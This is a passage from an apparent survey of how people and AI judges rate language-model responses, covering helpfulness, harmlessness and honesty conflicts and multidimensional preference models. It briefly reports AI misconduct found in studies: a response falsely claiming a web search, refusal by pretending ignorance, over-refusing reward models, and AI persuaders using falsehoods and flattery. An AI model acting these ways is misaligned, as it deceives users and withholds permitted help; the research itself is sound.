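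The two results don't contradict each other in principle, since five criteria can agree with one another while the verdict depends on something else. A more likely explanation is that the results concern different things. The unexplained variance is in individual verdicts, while the rank correlations seem to compare whole models, though Feuer and colleagues don't say this explicitly.

Suppose general quality has a variance of 1 across models, and each score for a single response adds independent noise with a variance of 9. Scores on two criteria then have a correlation of 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging each model's scores over 500 prompts reduces the noise variance to 9 / 500 = 0.018 and raises the correlation to 1 / 1.018 = 0.98. If the overall verdict is equally noisy, five criteria together explain 4% of the variance in single verdicts and 98% of the variance in averaged verdicts.

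Some of the unexplained variance may also come from the instructions, which had the judges decide how much each criterion mattered for the task at hand. One equation for all 500 prompts can't capture weights that change from prompt to prompt. This explanation requires a response's scores to differ across criteria, because a weighted average of five equal scores is the same whatever the weights. Feuer and colleagues also counted unreadable answers as ties, which may have added noise. These answers made up 13% of DeepSeek's scores in the setting where 90% of the variance was unexplained.

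Feuer and colleagues interpret the high correlations as a sign that the judges failed to distinguish the criteria. But one of their sets of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, which is better in most respects. The instructions also linked correctness and conciseness directly, by stating that short answers typically score higher on both. When the researchers had correctness, conciseness and style judged separately, the scores changed a lot but the model rankings stayed largely the same. The rankings therefore don't depend on scoring all the criteria at once, whereas they would if they came mainly from a halo effect.

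### Why Elo-style ratings look one-dimensional

Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings. It turns each verdict into a win or a loss, counts strong preferences three times, and fits a Bradley-Terry model that gives each language model one score. When Feuer and colleagues analysed these ratings instead of single verdicts, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall result.

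Each model is compared only with the baseline, so the data contain no cycles for the conversion to hide. The argument that the conversion hides disagreement by forcing the verdicts into a transitive order could apply if every model were compared with every other. Averaging over 500 prompts is enough to produce the result.

The small number of models also inflates the figure. Each set had only ten or twelve models. An equation with five weights and a constant would explain about half of the variance in a dozen random numbers. The version with curves and interactions has 21 coefficients, so with one rating per model it could fit any set of results perfectly.

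Leaderboards average people's votes in the same way. A leaderboard can rank models very consistently on every criterion even if people weigh several qualities against one another each time they choose a response. The consistent ranking is evidence about the models' average performance, but not that one score explains the individual choices.

### AI judges are poor stand-ins for people

An AI judge's ratings can have fewer dimensions than people's ratings of the same texts. Xiao and colleagues also tested G-Eval, which uses a language model to score summaries. Its scores for different attributes often correlated above 0.70, while no expert's ratings of coherence and consistency correlated above 0.41. When G-Eval used GPT-4, its coherence scores agreed more closely with the experts' ratings of fluency and relevance (0.75 for both) than with their ratings of coherence (0.65).

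No simple correction would turn the AI judges' figures into human ones, because the bias doesn't always run in the same direction. On the English essays, the AI judges generally had less residual halo than the trained raters. The causes also differ. When an AI judge writes five scores in one answer, it has the earlier scores in its context as it produces each new one, and its prompt may tell it how the criteria are related. A human rater may be influenced by a confident tone or by what they have heard about the model. The attribute ratings in UltraFeedback also come from an AI, so a factor analysis of them would show how many dimensions there are in that AI's judgments, but not how many there are in people's.

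## Do helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty come apart?

Most of the human ratings discussed so far come from conversations where little could go wrong. To test whether people judge helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately, researchers need to have them rate each by name, on requests where a response could do harm or mislead.

### Training on one attribute at a time

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported an early large test of helpfulness against harmlessness in 2022. People judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. In the harmlessness task, they picked the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the less preferred one.

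The researchers trained reward models of seven sizes on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. If the two attributes were unrelated, it would have been right about half the time, so it must have learned something that predicts the wrong answer. A plausible candidate is whether the response does what the user asks, which raters prefer in ordinary conversations but not when the user is planning a bank robbery.

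Mixing the data mostly solved the problem, especially for large models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters (adjustable numbers), but by only 1.5% in the largest, which had 52 billion. They suggest that the models may learn to classify the conversation and then score the response accordingly, as a person might give harmlessness more weight for a question about drug doses than for a limerick.

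The experiment can't show how often the more helpful response is also the more harmful one, because nobody judged the same two responses on both attributes. The prompts and instructions also differed between the two attributes.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the comparison on the same data with 54 small reward models and tested them on newer benchmarks. These are the average accuracies on two sets of pairs, where guessing would score 50%:

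| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard pairs) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Pairs where the worse response looks helpful (LLMBar, adversarial instructions) | 22.8% | 64.7% | 22.3% |

The harmlessness-only models had mostly learned to prefer refusals. On one safety test, they were right in 98.7% of cases that called for a refusal, but in only 5.8% of cases that called for an answer. Their low score on ordinary instructions is therefore weak evidence about whether people find harmless responses unhelpful.

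Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that models trained on both kinds of data often do worse than the specialised ones. On the 17 helpfulness tests, though, the mixed models averaged 50.3%, only about one point below the helpfulness-only models' 51.3%. The researchers also measured retention, which is the share of items the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialised model got right. Retention averaged only 57% on those tests, but a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that mixing destroyed anything. If the two specialised models always made opposite choices, one of them would be right on every item, and retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy.

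### Judging the same responses twice

For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset from Peking University, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare two responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also give a single overall preference. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project from the same university, shows how the labels can differ. Someone asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other answers in full. The refusal is more harmless, but the full answer counts as more helpful.

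Many people would object that the second response isn't helpful at all. Askell and colleagues would probably agree, since they defined help as serving people's best interests. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines instead define helpfulness by how accurate and informative a response is and how well it follows instructions. They tell annotators to judge safety independently, and warn that safety often conflicts with the other criteria when a request is unsafe. A correct and complete recipe for a bomb would meet every criterion except safety. Some of the conflict between helpfulness and safety in the data therefore comes from how the two are defined.

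Even with these definitions, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness often agree. When a user asked how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, one response explained how, and the other warned that bribery is illegal and suggested a lawyer. Annotators rated the warning more helpful and less harmful. But when another user asked how to steal classified files, both responses gave instructions, and annotators found one more helpful and the other less harmful.

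*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such conflicts in 53.8% of response pairs in BeaverTails, an older dataset of safety-related questions with the same two labels. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicts in 50% to 60% of pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, although the labels came from reward models and the paper's method selected the pairs.

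Taken at face value, a conflict rate of 53.8% means that the two labels are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.08. Two coin tosses also disagree half the time, so those figures don't show strong opposition.

However, annotator errors mask some of the conflict. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that annotators agreed on which response was more helpful 62.4% of the time, and on which was more harmless 60.9% of the time. Suppose each pair has a right answer on each attribute, and each annotator independently finds it with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so p is about 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.73 for harmlessness. If each label came from one annotator, the measured correlation between the two attributes would be only 23% of the true one. The true correlation would then be about −0.33, and the more helpful response would be the less harmless one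 in about two-thirds of pairs.

Reward models show even more conflict, partly because training averages out some of the annotators' noise. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared a helpfulness model with a harmlessness model on new responses and found that they ranked pairs in the same order only 26% of the time, both on BeaverTails and on Anthropic's data. But reward models can exaggerate the conflict if they equate harmlessness with refusal.

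We need separate numbers for helpfulness and harmlessness because neither determines the other. Some responses, like the warning about bribery, do well on both, and others do badly on both. If the more helpful response were always the more harmful one, a single number running from refusal to full compliance would describe both attributes, so conflict alone doesn't prove that there are two dimensions.

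### Why people agree less about the overall choice

Dai and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more often when they labelled helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% agreement) than when they gave one overall label (61.7%). The researchers argue that separate labels spare annotators the confusion of trading one attribute against the other.

The drop could mean that annotators weigh the attributes differently. But it could also occur if everybody had the same weights. Suppose everyone weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally, and response A leads by 2 points on helpfulness but trails by 1.6 on harmlessness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judgments look like this:

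| Judgment | A's lead | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.0 | 88% | 79% |
| Harmlessness | −1.6 | 17% | 72% |
| Overall | 0.2 | 55% | 51% |

The overall choice is nearly 50/50 because the two leads almost cancel out. Lower agreement on the overall label is therefore compatible with everyone sharing one score.

Ji and colleagues report higher agreement, about 85%, between crowdworkers and the team that checked their work. But their annotators saw labels and reasons suggested by GPT-4, so this figure doesn't measure how often people agree independently.

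### What can raters know about honesty?

Honesty is harder to study because the word covers several things. Accuracy is whether the claims in a response are true. Expressed confidence is how sure the response sounds. Candour is whether the response fairly represents the information the model had, including whether it really looked something up. Raters can see how confident a response sounds, but they can judge accuracy only if they know the answer or check it. They usually can't judge candour, because they don't see what information the model had.

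Anthropic's researchers wrote a test example that involves all three qualities. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it claims to have searched Google and gives a fluent explanation, but it says there are 270 electors in total, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The 2022 reward models scored the second response much higher. They got 86% of the test right, and their three most confident errors were all failures of honesty. The researchers note that such polished falsehoods probably differ from the responses in the models' training data.

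The crowdworkers who supplied the training data had the same difficulty. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. They often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, which the researchers describe as probably among the easiest lies to catch.

The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines treat accuracy as the most important part of helpfulness, so honesty has no label of its own. Annotators are also supposed to discard a pair if both responses are wrong, and to set aside questions that require expert knowledge. These rules are sensible quality control, but they remove many of the cases in which a response could seem helpful and be false.

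In ordinary rating data, honesty and helpfulness rarely seem to conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) found that correctness and helpfulness ratings favoured different responses in only 2.7% of HelpSteer pairs, excluding ties. But these ratings record what people believed to be correct. If a rater misses an error, both ratings will be too high and will still agree. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the ratings, the rate of conflict with helpfulness was higher, at 18.1% for honesty and 19.2% for truthfulness. The difference could come from the rater, the responses or the definitions, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 noticed more errors than people did.

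Raters can care a great deal about accuracy and still appear not to. Suppose a false response seems 0.5 points better than a true one, but loses 2 points with anyone who notices the error. People who miss it choose the false response 62% of the time, and people who notice it do so only 18% of the time. The overall result depends on how many notice:

| Share of raters who notice the error | How often raters choose the false response |
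|---|---|
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 27% |

The raters' values are the same in every row, so a model of their choices may give accuracy a low weight only because errors were hard to spot.

### Approval and verified truth

The clearest sign that approval can differ from verified accuracy is that crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where researchers found the most. Leaderboards provide a weaker sign. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with HUMAINE's participants while ranking only 13th on HELM, a set of technical benchmarks. Petrova and colleagues call this a gap between technical accuracy and human preference, but it concerns one model, and the two rankings cover different tasks.

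Persuasion experiments test whether people recognise falsehoods under more controlled conditions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered quiz questions while either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one. Still, people followed it towards wrong answers less than half the time.

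*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined what human and language-model persuaders wrote. The models made false statements in 51% of their conversations and the people in 49% of theirs. Persuaders hardly ever misled with technically true statements alone. Flattery early in a conversation strongly predicted whether the persuader succeeded.

These studies measure what people came to believe, not which response they preferred. They are relevant because someone who has accepted a false answer has no reason to mark it down for inaccuracy. A full test would ask people to choose between responses that experts had already checked for accuracy, then show them the errors and ask them to choose again. A change in their choices would show how much they value accuracy once they know about the errors.

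Honesty and harmlessness don't always go together either. An accurate bomb recipe is more dangerous than one that doesn't work. A model that refuses by pretending not to know the recipe is harmless but dishonest. In medical advice, though, a false claim can cause harm. Datasets that label only helpfulness and harmlessness can't show how people weigh honesty in such cases.

### HUMAINE's main study

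HUMAINE's main study covered 28 models. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then chose a winner or a tie, both overall and on each of the four attributes from the pilot.

Ties made up 10% of the overall judgments but 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues also give figures for communication style, where 17% to 20% of judgments were ties, depending on the age group, and for task performance and reasoning, where 32% to 39% were.

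If 65% of comparisons ended in a tie on trust and only 10% in an overall tie, then in at least 55% of comparisons people preferred one model overall without reporting any difference in trust. A single dimension could still explain this, because a small difference in general quality might be enough for someone to pick a favourite but not to call one model more ethical.

The rankings are better evidence that the attributes differ. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and fluidity (how smoothly the conversation went). Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. If a single score per model determined every ranking, the models would appear in the same order on each attribute, apart from differences due to chance.

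Chance could explain some of the differences. Each attribute has about 24,000 judgments. On trust, 65% of them are ties, which leaves about 8,400 with a winner, or some 600 per model. A win rate based on 600 comparisons has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues say that many models in the lower part of the overall ranking are statistically indistinguishable. A shift from second to twelfth is more convincing than a shift of one or two places, but the distance in rank doesn't measure the difference in quality.

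### Why were there so many ties on trust and safety?

The 28 models may have been equally trustworthy and safe. All were recent, and their developers had presumably trained them to avoid obvious harm. If so, people do care about safety, but it no longer helps them choose between models, much as coherence became less informative in HelpSteer2.

The conversations may also never have tested safety. People were looking for information in 71.5% of them and wanted personal advice in 10.5%. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, followed by sport, technology and cooking. Two models that give equally safe answers about football can still respond very differently to someone planning a crime. Petrova and colleagues favour this explanation and recommend studying safety with specialised scenarios.

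They also suggest that the quality may be hard to assess. A participant who can't check a health claim might choose a tie because they don't know which model to trust. Because trust, ethics and safety share one question, someone who finds one model more reliable and the other more cautious may also choose a tie.

The average doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If 75% of conversations raised no issue of trust or safety and ended in ties 80% of the time, while the other 25% ended in ties only 20% of the time, the overall tie rate would still be 65%. Researchers could test the second explanation by giving the same models risky prompts. Many of the ties should disappear if the original conversations were too tame, but they should remain if the models really are equally safe.

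### How the choice of prompts decides the result

On ordinary prompts, harmlessness rarely conflicts with helpfulness or honesty. Few responses are harmful, and those that are, such as a recipe that leaves chicken undercooked, are usually less helpful too. On a risky prompt, the user's goal is itself harmful. Each correct step in a plan for a robbery makes the response both more useful for that goal and more dangerous.

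The conflict rates in existing datasets fit this pattern. Li and colleagues counted a pair as conflicting if any two attributes favoured different responses. That becomes more likely with every attribute, so the last column gives the rate for unrelated labels:

| Dataset | Number of attributes | Pairs with a conflict | If the labels were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (safety questions) | 2 | 53.8% | 50.0% |
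| HelpSteer (general requests) | 3 | 11.9% | 75.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.9% | 87.5% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.9% | 93.8% |

The contrast is partly due to the prompts, but also to HelpSteer's lack of harmlessness ratings and to how conflicts are counted. Human ratings on a five-point scale often tie, whereas reward models' scores rarely do. Vu and colleagues used reward models and found conflicts in 58% to 80% of their selected HelpSteer pairs.

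Qualities don't always rise and fall together in ordinary tasks, either. *Which Preferences to Train On?* found close to 50% agreement between pairs of qualities in summaries of online posts, which suggests that the qualities were nearly unrelated.

A researcher can therefore get very different results from the same people by changing the mix of prompts. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 10% of ordinary pairs and 75% of risky ones. If 10% of the prompts are risky, the overall conflict rate is 16.5%. If 90% are risky, it is 68.5%. Mixing prompts can also hide the relationship between the two attributes. Suppose they correlate at 0.6 on ordinary prompts and −0.6 on risky ones, and each attribute has the same average and spread on both kinds of prompt. An equal mixture then gives a correlation of zero, and a factor analysis would treat the attributes as unrelated even though they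 are correlated on each kind of prompt.

People's ratings of harm depend heavily on the request. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved a danger to children, explained 27.3% of the variance in the ratings. The raters' personal characteristics explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed those characteristics to interact. People disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm. But the researchers chose the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, and with a narrower range, the prompts' features would have explained less of the variance.

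Even when a prompt is risky, the responses may also be all safe or all unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check the safety of responses in two datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the model classed 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe, since annotators only had to mark the safer of the two. In Anthropic's data, it classed 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe. PKU-SafeRLHF therefore mostly shows how people choose between degrees of harm, while Anthropic's data contains many pairs that involve little harm.

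The conflict also depends on which alternatives people see. If they can choose only between full instructions and "I can't help with that", they must choose between helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers described a better option, a "hostage negotiator" response that explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Their models had little chance to learn this, because crowdworkers in the harmlessness task always picked the more harmful response. Harmless responses can also be helpful. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), a classifier judged only 19% of the harmless responses in BeaverTails to be unhelpful. Li, Zhang and colleagues had language models write new responses meant to be both more helpful and more harmless than the two originals. Training on them raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness scores on BeaverTails, although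 reward models rather than people gave those scores.

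## How can a model give each person different weights?

A model can give each response a position on several dimensions and each person their own weights on those dimensions. It can then represent two people who prefer different responses because they weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently, which a single shared score can't do.

### A weight vector for each rater

The model extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

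P(rater j prefers a to b) = σ(w_j · (q_a − q_b))

q_a and q_b list the positions of the two responses on each dimension, and w_j is rater j's weight vector. The dot means that we multiply each weight by the matching difference and add up the results. σ is the logistic function, as before.

Suppose response a is one unit more helpful than b and one unit less harmless, so q_a − q_b = (1, −1). Two raters judge the pair:

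| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Weighted difference | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 73% |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | 27% |

If we pool equal numbers of their choices, a wins 50% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives a and b the same score, even though each rater clearly prefers one of them.

Psychometricians call this kind of model a multidimensional item response model, because the chance of a given answer depends on several latent traits. They use such models for exams where a question may require both algebra and reading. Here, the traits are the rater's weights, and each pair of responses corresponds to an exam question.

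*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) applies the same formula to shoppers and products. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which everybody has the same vector. With no limit on the number of dimensions, we couldn't use one person's choices to predict another's, and a model of 1,000 raters and 500 responses would have to learn 500,000 separate values. With two dimensions, it needs only two numbers per rater and two per response, or 3,000 in all.

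Negahban and colleagues point out that a shopper's choices among cars can help predict their choices among watches, even though nobody compares a car with a watch. The same applies to prompts, since someone who favours caution in medical answers may also favour it in legal ones.

### When everybody's weights point the same way

Suppose every rater's weights are a multiple of one shared vector w, so that w_j = c_j × w, where c_j is positive. Then:

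w_j · (q_a − q_b) = c_j × (s_a − s_b), where s_a = w · q_a and s_b = w · q_b

All raters now share one score for each response and differ only in c_j, which measures how consistently they follow that score. A rater with weights (3, 1) chooses a over b 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a rater with weights (1.5, 0.5), but both rank any set of responses in the same order. Evidence against a shared score therefore has to show that raters' weights differ in direction, not just in length.

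Pooled choices can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when all raters give the responses the same scores. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, half the raters have a consistency of 0.5, and the other half have a consistency of 3. A beats B 79% of the time, and B beats C equally often. The log-odds rule then requires A to beat C 93% of the time, but the true rate is 86%. Strong stochastic transitivity still holds, because every rater's chance of choosing the better response rises with the gap in scores.

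Responses can also vary along one dimension without raters sharing a score. If the responses to a prompt differ only in how far they comply with a request, one number describes each of them. But some raters may give compliance a positive weight and others a negative one, in which case the two groups will rank the responses in exactly opposite orders.

### The same choices on different axes

As in factor analysis, the choices don't determine the axes. Let h be a response's helpfulness and s its harmlessness. We can replace them with "general quality", h + s, and "permissiveness", h − s:

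1.5h + 0.5s = 1 × (h + s) + 0.5 × (h − s)

0.5h + 1.5s = 1 × (h + s) − 0.5 × (h − s)

On the new axes, the two raters agree about general quality and differ only over permissiveness, while on the old axes, one cares more about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. Both descriptions give every choice the same probability, so we can't determine which is right from overall comparisons, however many we collect. We could also stretch an axis without changing these probabilities, by doubling every response's position on it and halving the weight every rater gives it.

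Researchers can give a dimension a definite meaning by asking raters about specific attributes. For example, they can also ask which response is more helpful and require those answers to depend only on the first dimension. But that dimension will then reflect whatever raters mean by "helpful", including any halo effect.

### Ideal points

A weighted sum can't represent someone who likes medium-length answers best, because a weight on length favours either the longest response or the shortest. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed ideal-point models for preferences like this. In these models, each person has a favourite position and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

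Suppose response a has 200 words and response b has 400. In hundreds of words, their lengths are x_a = 2 and x_b = 4. For a rater whose ideal length is u, in the same units, let the log-odds of choosing a be (x_b − u)² − (x_a − u)². If the ideal is 250 words, the log-odds are 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, so the rater has an 88% chance of choosing a. If the ideal is 350 words, the log-odds are −2, and the chance falls to 12%.

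Multiplying out the squares shows how this relates to weights:

(x_b − u)² − (x_a − u)² = 2u × (x_a − x_b) − (x_a² − x_b²)

This is a weighted sum with two dimensions, length and length squared. The weight on length is 2u, which varies between raters, and the weight on length squared is −1 for everyone. An ideal-point model therefore needs one dimension to describe the same choices that a weighted model describes with two, so a count of dimensions means little unless we know which model produced it.

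*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies ideal points to AI responses. In one version of the model, each user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototype points that all users share. The model learns the prototypes from everybody's choices, so for a new user it only has to learn the weight of each prototype. Another version uses products instead of distances, and its prototypes depend on the prompt, so it is a weight-vector model whose weights change with the prompt.

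Ideal points suit qualities that a response can have too much of, such as length, humour or caution. A simple weight makes more sense for accuracy. In *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items*, Furr and Fu (2025) recommend ideal-point models for social and political attitudes, where moderate positions matter, but note that models without ideal points are simpler and easier to estimate.

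### Types of rater and group effects

A mixture model sorts people into a few types, each with its own score for every response. Negahban and colleagues show that this model is also a special case of the weight-vector model. With three types, each response has three scores, and a person's weight vector has a 1 for their own type and a 0 for the other two.

A population with two types of rater can make different choices from one in which everyone has the average weights. Suppose response a is 4 units more helpful than b and 2 units less harmless. A rater with weights of 1.5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness chooses a 99% of the time, and a rater with the weights reversed chooses it 27% of the time, so an equal mixture of the two chooses it 63% of the time. If everyone had the average weights, (1, 1), they would choose it 88% of the time.

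*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture in which the share of each type depends on the prompt. The model adapts to a new user by shifting weight towards the types that best predict the choices in a small set of examples. In the original example, if the two types are equally likely at first, one choice of *a* would, in the simplest setting, raise the weight on the first type from 50% to 73%, and a second would raise it to 88%.

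Shen and colleagues also prove that the error of a single Bradley-Terry model has a lower limit, which rises as the types diverge. But when a prompt has only two responses, a single score gap can reproduce any pooled rate of choosing one over the other. A mixture's advantage therefore comes from prompts with more responses, or from knowing something about the person choosing.

A model can also predict a person's weights from characteristics such as age and education, as Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) do in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. In their example, a scientist who asks "What is a star?" may want to read about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old would rather hear about a giant glowing ball. To keep the model small, they assume that only a few combinations of personal characteristics matter. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features of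 each response, a full model needs 81,920 numbers, but a model that uses two combinations needs only about 8,200.

A model that uses only recorded characteristics, such as age and education, gives the same weights to everyone who shares them. A hierarchical model avoids this by adding together the population's average weights, an adjustment for the person's group, and a personal deviation. It also pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. Suppose a group's average weight on helpfulness is 1, with a variance of 0.25 between members, and one member's few choices suggest a weight of 2, with an error variance of 0.75. The model gives their own data a share of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or a quarter, and estimates a weight of 1.25. As they make more choices, the error variance shrinks and the estimate moves closer to what their own data suggest.

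### How personality tests use forced choices

Psychologists have faced a similar problem in personality testing. On ordinary questionnaires, some people agree with nearly everything and others give whatever answer looks best. Forced-choice questionnaires instead ask them which of two or more statements describes them best, such as one about staying calm and one about keeping promises.

The old way to score forced-choice questionnaires was to give points for each choice. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, explain that everybody then receives the same total, so nobody can score highly on every trait, and comparisons between people make little sense. According to *A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires*, the expected correlation between scores on D traits is −1/(D − 1), or −0.25 for five traits.

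Thurstonian item response models solve this by describing how people choose. The appeal of statement i to a person is:

t_i = μ_i + λ_i × η_a + ε_i

μ_i is the statement's average appeal, η_a is the person's level of trait a, λ_i is the statement's loading on that trait, and ε_i is random error. The person picks the statement with the greater appeal. If statement k measures trait b, the chance that they pick i is:

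P(i over k) = Φ((μ_i − μ_k + λ_i × η_a − λ_k × η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²))

Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, and ψ_i² and ψ_k² are the variances of the two errors.

The multi-unidimensional pairwise preference model, or MUPP, instead assumes that people first consider whether they agree with each statement separately. The probability of choosing the first statement is then the probability of agreeing with only the first, divided by the probability of agreeing with exactly one of the two. If someone has an 80% chance of agreeing with the first statement and a 60% chance of agreeing with the second, they agree with only the first with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and with only the second with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. They therefore choose the first with probability 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%.

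The odds of agreement are 4 for the first statement and 1.5 for the second, and 4 / (4 + 1.5) is also 73%. So MUPP is a Bradley-Terry model in which a statement's score is the person's log-odds of agreeing with it. The original version uses an ideal-point curve for agreement. *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* uses a simpler version, in which agreement rises steadily with the trait. Furr and Fu show that, for pairs of statements, this version is nearly equivalent to the Thurstonian model, apart from the shape of the curve. The two models differ more when people rank three or more statements.

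### What changes when people judge responses

Both forced-choice models fit the formula at the start of this section. If a person's trait levels are their weights, the calm statement has position (λ_i, 0) and the promises statement has position (0, λ_k). The average appeal μ is an extra dimension that everyone gives the same weight.

Psychologists write each statement to measure one trait, so they know in advance which loadings are zero, and those zeros fix the axes. An AI response has some degree of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so researchers need another way to fix the axes, such as attribute questions.

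Many people also answer the same personality statements, so psychologists can estimate each statement's loadings accurately. Most AI responses get only one or a few judgments, so a neural network has to predict their positions from the text, just as a reward model predicts scores. Chen and colleagues learn a transformation that turns a language model's internal representation of the text into positions that fit people's choices.

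If each rater judges responses to only one prompt, the axes for different prompts may not match. We could then describe one prompt's responses by helpfulness and harmlessness and another's by general quality and permissiveness without changing any prediction. Raters who judge responses to several prompts link the axes, as do shared features of the text.

The choice of pairs matters too. If every pair has a difference of (1, −1), raters with weights (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 2) behave identically, since the weighted difference is 1 for both. A pair with a difference of (1, 1) separates them, because the second rater chooses the better response 99% of the time and the first only 88%. The equivalent in personality tests is to pair a favourable statement with an unfavourable one. Jansen and Schulze consider this counterproductive, since forced choice is supposed to prevent people from picking the more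 flattering answer. This objection matters much less when people judge AI responses, because they aren't describing themselves.

### What anonymous choices can't reveal

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that if we don't know who made each choice, we can't tell why people split evenly between two responses. Everyone may be undecided, two groups may have opposite preferences, or people may consider the responses tied and pick one because they have to. Collecting more anonymous choices would confirm the 50% split but not reveal its cause.

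To detect opposed groups, researchers can ask the same people again:

| Population | Two different raters disagree | A rater disagrees with their own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody chooses a 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| Half choose a 73% of the time, half 27% | 50% | 39% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two disagreement rates is exactly half of what they call persistent disagreement, a measure of how much people's underlying preferences vary. With a hundred repeated judgments, the standard error of the 39% estimate would be about 5 points. This assumes that people make a fresh judgment each time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, even undecided raters will look like opposed groups. Letting raters call a tie reveals ties that they couldn't report in a forced choice.

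Repeating one question shows that people disagree, but not what they disagree about. Suppose half of one population likes long answers and the other half likes short ones just as strongly, while another population is split in the same way over jokes. Both populations will split 50–50 on every pair of answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, use this kind of example to prove that one comparison per person can't reveal how widely weights vary. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of weights, given unlimited people and a free choice of questions. In the first population, people who choose the longer answer to one prompt will tend to choose the longer answer to another, but in the second population they won't.

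Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to reveal the population's average weights. They assume that everybody's weight vector has the same length, so nobody has stronger preferences overall than anyone else. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) allow any strength, and prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous choices then can't even show which response has the higher average score. Suppose two-thirds of raters choose a over b 75% of the time, and the rest do so only 2% of the time. Response a wins 50.7% of the pooled choices, but b's average score is higher by about 0.56. If all raters chose a 50.7% of the time, the pooled data would be identical, but a would have the higher average. A developer who wants to maximise average satisfaction therefore has to assume something about how strongly people feel or collect more than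 anonymous choices.

Asking people how strong their preference is would help. Ge and colleagues find that one comparison per person is usually enough to recover the whole distribution of weights if it also records whether the preference is strong. The eight-point scale in the early work on Claude recorded this kind of information. But the proof requires "strong" to mean the same thing to everybody, and some people say "much better" more readily than others.

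Another option is to show people three responses at once and ask them to pick the best. Suppose A and B are nearly identical, C is very different, and people split evenly on every pair. If the people who like A also like B, about half will pick C, and the rest will divide between A and B. If people's opinions of the three are unrelated, each response will get a third. The pairwise choices are the same in both cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that best-of-three choices reveal how preferences for different responses are correlated, while pairwise choices can't. The proof assumes that people's scores follow a normal distribution.

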